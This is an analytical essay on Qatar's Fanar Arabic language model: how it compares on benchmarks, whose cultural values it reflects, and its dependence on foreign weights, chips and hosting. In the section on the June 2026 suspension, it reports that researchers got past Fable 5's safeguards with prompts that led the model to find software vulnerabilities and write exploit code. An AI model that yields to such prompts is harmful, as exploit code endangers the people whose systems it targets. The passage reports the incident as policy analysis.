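| Jais 3 (32B) | 88.6 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 89.5 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.0 | 89.8 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.9 | 93.8 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.6 | 95.7 | 98.9 |

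Fanar 2.0's culture scores are implausibly low. The 13-country test offers three options per question, so guessing would score about 33%, and Fanar 1.0 scored 77%. Something probably went wrong in running the newer model or reading its answers.

QCRI's own figure of 74.7 on the exam questions is a fairer basis for comparison. The Jais team first removed the 5.3% of questions it judged faulty. Even if Fanar had got all of those wrong, removing them would raise its score only to about 79. That is still 10 points below Gemma 4, a general-purpose model of similar size, and 15 below GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because the different answer format could also change Fanar's score, but the gap is large.

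The Jais team's method slightly favours the strongest models. The team checked for faults only in questions that at least one strong model had failed, and two of the three AI judges that decided which questions to drop, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were also being tested. This can't explain much of the gap on the 13-country culture test, where the team removed only 2% of the questions. The team also had good reason to want an Arabic model to win, but it still reports that the best foreign models beat its own on most of these tests.

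Claims to lead in Arabic don't last long. In August, *Jais 2* (2026) ranked its own 70-billion-parameter model first on average across four culture tests. Three months later, *Jais 3* put that model nine points behind Gemma 4 on the 13-country test.

*Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026) ranked GPT-5 first at translating between dialects and Modern Standard Arabic, in both directions, although dialects might seem a safer speciality for Arabic developers. ALLaM was among the weaker Arabic models at choosing replies that suited the culture of a conversation.

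### Is a dedicated Arabic model still worth having?

The best foreign models are already ahead of Fanar on knowledge of Arabic and Arab life. Fanar's defenders can fairly reply that general models still serve Arabic speakers worse than English speakers. *Jais 3* cites a 2025 study by Xuan and colleagues in which three open models scored 7 to 15 points lower in Arabic than in English. Extra training in Arabic also helps. It raised the Jais 3 models' average Arabic scores by 9 to 35 points over those of the general models they started from.

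The benefit is greatest in small models. The 3.7-billion-parameter version of Jais 3 beat every other model of its size on all ten tests of culture, religion and language. Among models of about 30 billion parameters, Gemma 4 came first on seven of the ten. Jais 3 beats the big foreign models at following instructions specific to written Arabic, such as using the Arabic comma exactly three times, but its developers wrote that test and trained their models on similar tasks.

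Small models matter to institutions with modest hardware, but Fanar-27B isn't especially small. A ministry that can run it can probably also run Gemma 4 or the 32-billion-parameter Jais 3, which both have open weights and appear to answer questions about Arab culture better. Elmagarmid conceded only that closed foreign services may be more powerful. The Jais results suggest he should concede the same about models an institution can run privately. QCRI could catch up quickly by building the next Fanar on a newer base model, as it did last time.

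Most of these tests, however, measure whether a model knows a norm, not whether it follows it. A model may know that Islam forbids alcohol and still put rum in a cake recipe for someone who asks in Arabic. QCRI's human ratings suggest that Fanar is better at avoiding such mistakes than the general models it was tested against. Repeating those ratings with GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash would test Elmagarmid's claim more directly than another set of multiple-choice questions. The comparison should include a version in which the foreign model gets a paragraph of instructions about Arab norms. QCRI itself used such instructions to get culturally suitable training answers from foreign models, so they may remove much of Fanar's advantage.

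### Whose values?

"Arab values" could mean many things, and Fatehkia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to represent differences among Arab communities. They looked for sharp contrasts with the West and for norms that Arab societies widely recognise. That is a reasonable way to catch problems like the rum cake, but it works less well on questions that divide Arabs.

In one of QCRI's examples, a user writes in Arabic that their parents disapprove of their way of life and asks whether to keep a distance from them. The sample answer says it is fine to set boundaries or step back to protect one's mental health. QCRI labels this answer safe but culturally misaligned. Many Arab parents and many of their children would agree with QCRI, but plenty of Arabs would find the answer sensible.

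The AI judges' guide also rewards taking sides. It gives top marks to answers that uphold family, religious and social values, and a middling 3 to an answer that "balances conflicting values without clear deference to regional norms". Qatar's communications minister has promised "balanced perspectives" from Fanar, but a balanced answer on a question such as male guardianship could lose marks under this guide. The models that wrote the sample answers, both Arab and Western, were also instructed not to say whose values they were representing. FanarGuard therefore learned to approve of answers that present a contested norm as plain advice.

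Fanar-Sadiq handles disagreement better, at least within Sunni Islam. When Sunni schools of law divide an inheritance differently, its calculator shows the competing results side by side. It has no version for Shia Muslims, who are numerous in Iraq, Lebanon and Bahrain and follow different inheritance rules. Some developers have responded to the region's variety with narrower models. *Jais 3* lists Atlas-Chat for Moroccan Arabic and Nile-Chat for Egyptian, and the Emirati Falcon family gained Falcon-Emirati in October 2026. These models specialise in a country's language, but that does not settle whose values they should follow there.

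The Qatari state's influence is harder to assess. Fatehkia and colleagues say they compiled the list of sensitive topics from user complaints and their own additions, and they don't mention any role for the ministry that sponsors Fanar. The list's political heading covers relations between faiths and the role of religious leaders. None of the list's 27 topics concerns the conduct of a particular Arab government or the treatment of migrant workers. The test set includes some geopolitical questions, such as one about Israel's conquest of Palestine, which one model treated as a question about Islam's conquest. But the paper gives no separate results for political questions, so it can't show whether Fanar is even-handed about Qatar's rulers or their rivals. To find out, researchers could ask Fanar and a foreign model the same questions about several governments, including Qatar's, and have readers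 from different Arab countries rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

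## Does Fanar make Qatar less dependent on foreign AI?

Qatar might want its own model even if a foreign one gave better answers, because a foreign supplier can raise prices, change its terms or cut the country off. Abbas and colleagues write that QCRI designed, built and runs every part of Fanar 2.0 "with no dependency on external AI providers". That is roughly true of running Fanar day to day, but QCRI needed a lot of foreign technology to build the system and will need more to improve it.

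How sovereign Fanar is depends on the definition. In *Expert cautions against foreign AI dependence* (Varghese, 2026), Aref al-Tamimi, who manages QCRI's national cybersecurity research lab, says a country needs to own or at least control the computers, data, models and rules. In The National's *Why every Arab country is racing to build its own large language*, Hakim Hacid, who works at the Abu Dhabi institute that makes the Falcon models, asks for visibility into the whole system as well as ownership of it. Fanar does fairly well by al-Tamimi's definition but fails Hacid's, because QCRI can't see what Google trained Gemma on.

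| Layer | What Qatar controls | What comes from abroad | If the foreign supply stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | QCRI's web crawl, national institutions' texts, user logs | Public text collections, training answers written by foreign models | QCRI would keep its copies but have fewer sources of new examples |
| Model weights | QCRI's copies and its changes to them | Starting models from Google, Alibaba and Meta | Fanar would keep working |
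| Chips | 256 Nvidia H100s | The chips themselves, and US permission to export them | The present chips would run until they failed |
| Hosting | QCRI's own computing cluster | Google Cloud, in a role nobody has explained | Probably little, if QCRI now hosts everything |
| Staff | The team in Doha | Some of the Gulf's AI engineers | Projects would slow down |
| Updates | Retraining based on users' feedback | Newer starting models | Fanar would fall further behind |

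### Google's model and its terms

Fanar relies on Gemma for more than its main language model. QCRI built the safety filter from a small Gemma model and uses Gemma to rephrase users' questions before the system routes them. An Alibaba model helps Fanar-Sadiq search religious texts. QCRI has its own copies of all these models, so neither Google nor Alibaba can switch them off.

Abbas and colleagues call Gemma's licence "permissive". Google's terms for Gemma 3 allow users to modify the model and sell services based on it, but they also ban a list of uses, and anyone who passes on a modified version has to pass on the bans. If a user breaks the terms, Google can end the licence, and the user must then delete Gemma and any model derived from it, which would include Fanar-27B. Qatar therefore holds its national model on conditions set by an American company, although Google would probably have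 to go to court to enforce them in Doha and has little reason to pursue a research institute.

QCRI also used closed commercial models, which it can't download. Abbas and colleagues report using OpenAI's GPT-4o to fill in missing details about the poems that trained Fanar's poetry model, and Google's Gemini to translate and invent examples that taught Fanar to use tools. They also say that closed models had only limited supporting roles and "no influence" on how the finished system behaves. These uses contradict that claim, because training examples influence a model's behaviour. QCRI could replace these services with open models, which already wrote much of its other training material.

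### Chips and export rules

Qatar has no substitute for American chips. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export chips like the H100 to a group of countries that includes Qatar. The US government can therefore limit how far QCRI expands, although it can't easily disable chips already in Doha.

Qatar's neighbours are buying chips on a much larger scale. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, reports that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the export of up to 35,000 newer Nvidia chips to the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Washington relaxed its export rules for the UAE in July 2026. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the US got in return. It is unclear whether Qatar has received similar treatment. The rules could tighten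 again, since some members of Congress want to add chip controls to this year's defence bill.

QCRI hopes to end its reliance on Google's weights with Fanar 3.0, which it plans to train from scratch. The design is a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the model, so training takes less computing. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a model with 3 billion parameters active for each token could process 8 trillion tokens on QCRI's 256 chips in about 16 days. These models tend to use chips less efficiently, so a month may be more realistic. QCRI could therefore train such a model without buying more chips. Finding enough good Arabic text may be harder, and Abbas and colleagues say the next version needs a much larger collection.

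### Hosting, partners and staff

Google Cloud was the "key Technology Provider" at the 2024 launch, but Middle East AI News did not explain what Google provided. According to the 2026 technical report, QCRI has a computing cluster on its premises and runs all of Fanar's infrastructure. Google's involvement may have ended with the first version.

HBKU's product page, *Fanar*, lists cloud and on-premises versions but doesn't name the cloud. The cloud's owner matters as well as its location. Google, for example, has data centres in Doha, but US courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

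Two recent partnerships could affect Qatar's dependence on foreign AI in opposite ways. One is with qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. HBKU says the partners will share infrastructure, study trust in AI and turn research into products, mainly through QCRI. This could give QCRI more Qatari-owned computing power, but HBKU hasn't said how much. The machines would probably still contain American chips.

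Qatar Foundation also has a memorandum with Scale AI, an American company best known for preparing training data. According to Gulf Times' *AI and cultural identity* (2026), it covers a regional centre, training for Qatari students, and joint research on AI ethics in relation to Arabic language and culture. Qatar would thus bring in an American partner for research on Arabic language and culture, the subject Qatar knows best. That may be worthwhile if the students learn skills they later use in Qatar.

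The government is trying to train more of its own specialists. It has started a scholarship programme in AI, cybersecurity, data analysis and cloud computing, and raised an allowance for computer engineers from 35% to 75%. The first students won't be experienced engineers for years. The investor Fadi Ghandour told The National that Gulf companies are meanwhile hiring many AI engineers from Jordan and Lebanon.

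### What a private installation protects

Elmagarmid is right that a closed installation can keep data private. A hospital can even disconnect the machines from the internet. It still has to protect patients' files from hackers and its own staff, and decide how long to keep records of what people asked the model.

The hospital also has to install every part of Fanar it wants to use. If its copy sends a recording to QCRI for transcription, or searches the web for details of a patient's rare illness, some of the patient's information leaves the hospital.

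Neither the public chat page nor the API, which other companies' apps use to send questions to Fanar, offers such protection. Abbas and colleagues say they anonymised the 705 real queries they used to test Fanar-Sadiq's question sorter. They also built about 40,000 training examples from logs of the religious question service, but don't mention anonymising those. People ask such services about their marriages, debts and sins, so the logs may be more sensitive than ordinary chat.

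Quran Chat, an outside app that runs on Fanar, warns users in its *Privacy Policy* (2026) that Fanar's privacy practices allow the provider to access what they submit in order "to improve their service". The app's summary doesn't mention how long QCRI keeps the questions or whether users can refuse. The university's general notice, HBKU's *Privacy Policy* (2018), is older than the Fanar project and so was not written with chatbots in mind.

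Foreign services also keep data. The American company Anthropic requires that data from users of its Fable model be retained for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It matters to a Qatari ministry that QCRI is subject to Qatari law and Anthropic to American law. But an Egyptian sends questions to a foreign institution whether they use the public version of Fanar or Anthropic's model.

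### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 Anthropic's customers saw how quickly a government can take away a hosted model. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards with prompts that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

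On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied even to foreigners living in the US and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic complied but objected that other companies' models could find the same flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that every model it tested could also produce the exploit code. Some observers suspected a political motive. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had already fallen out with the Trump administration over military uses of its models.

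On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic was working on a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

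Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the commerce secretary wrote that he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on rules for future models. OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over these models a "kill switch".

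That August, Al-Tamimi made the same argument for Qatar. He told Varghese that a hospital or ministry could be "left stranded by a decision taken in another capital", however loyal a customer it was. He presented Fanar as an example of sovereign AI and called for more spending on computing, staff and research. He also recommended a mix of commercial, open and domestic models, a more modest proposal than relying on domestic models alone. QCRI would benefit from the spending, but his main point doesn't depend on that.

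The episode shows that access can disappear without warning. It is a weaker example of institutions being stranded, because Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals can have come to depend on it, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. A similar order against a model that ministries had used for a year would do much more damage.

The episode also does not show that Fanar could replace a frontier model. Fanar trails the best foreign systems even on questions about Arab life, and a company that had bought Fable for difficult programming would have found it a poor substitute. Fanar could still translate letters or summarise reports during an interruption, provided that the institution using it had already installed and tested it and built software that could switch models.

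The foreign models Fanar is built on are much safer from such an order than a hosted service is. Anthropic could shut off Fable because it ran on computers the company controlled, whereas QCRI already has Gemma 3 on its own machines. An order against Google might keep the next Gemma from Qatar, but Fanar-27B would keep working.

### Could Qatar just download a foreign model?

Qatar could get the same protection without building Fanar if its ministries ran Gemma 4 or Jais 3 on their own machines. Neither the US nor the UAE could then easily take the model away.

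A ministry that downloads Gemma for free still needs people who can adapt it, find its mistakes and replace it when something better appears. Google doesn't owe the ministry that help, but QCRI can provide it and has already moved Fanar from one Google model to another. QCRI's staff also know how to train a model from scratch, which would matter if foreign companies stopped releasing the weights of good models. Eltabakh's point about training local experts is therefore stronger than the claim that Fanar itself is independent.

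However, this is a better argument for funding QCRI's team than for making ministries use its model. QCRI could install Gemma 4 for a ministry, maintain it, and add FanarGuard and the religious tools. The ministry would get local support, much of the cultural protection, and probably a stronger model. Fanar-27B would have to beat that combination to be the better choice.

### Whose sovereignty?

Fanar gives control to QCRI and the ministry that pays for it, and other users have to accept their decisions. Quran Chat's *Terms of Service* (2026) warn that its service depends on the "discretion" of Fanar's provider, whose limits may change without notice. The app's developers therefore still depend on an outside supplier, QCRI, that could cut them off.

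The risk of losing access to another country's model is one reason Arab states fund their own. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar in 2017 and did not restore them until 2021. If the region had relied on one model hosted in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi, Qatar could have lost access overnight. Separate teams can also focus on their own dialects and laws, and competition between them has improved the models quickly.

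The case for a shared model is that good Arabic text, chips and experts are scarce. National teams collect and clean many of the same web pages, and poorer countries can't afford to compete. A forum in Tangier in August 2026 called for a joint Arab-African model and a shared centre for data and AI, according to The Peninsula's *Arab call for developing Arab-African AI model* (2026). The forum wanted both to reflect the region's languages, cultures and economies.

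Countries could share the expensive work and still keep control if they jointly trained a base model and published its weights. Each could then adapt the model to its own norms and run it at home, and no host could withdraw it. They could also pool text. Ms Al Hassan of Arabic AI told The National that everyday conversation, speech in dialect and specialist material are missing. Each country is well placed to collect its own. QCRI already benefits from shared text, since it used public Arabic collections to train Fanar 2.0.

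### Who uses Fanar?

The best evidence that people use Fanar concerns religion. Abbas and colleagues report that the websites IslamWeb and IslamOnline use Fanar-Sadiq, and that it has handled millions of queries. They don't say how many people sent those queries, where they live or how many used it again. Quran Chat also uses Fanar, and its developers intend to keep it as their long-term AI engine.

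Fanar launched in 2024 with six apps, according to Middle East AI News. They included the public chatbot, an assistant for teachers, another for newsrooms and one that lets readers "talk" to books. The launch report doesn't show how many people later used them.

The evidence is weakest for the customers in Elmagarmid's privacy argument. HBKU lists companies and government bodies among Fanar's intended users, but no ministry, hospital or bank appears to have announced that it runs Fanar on its own machines. Some may do so without announcing it, since organisations with confidential data rarely publicise their systems. The nearest public example is Allama, a launch app, but it answers questions about government procedures, which aren't confidential.
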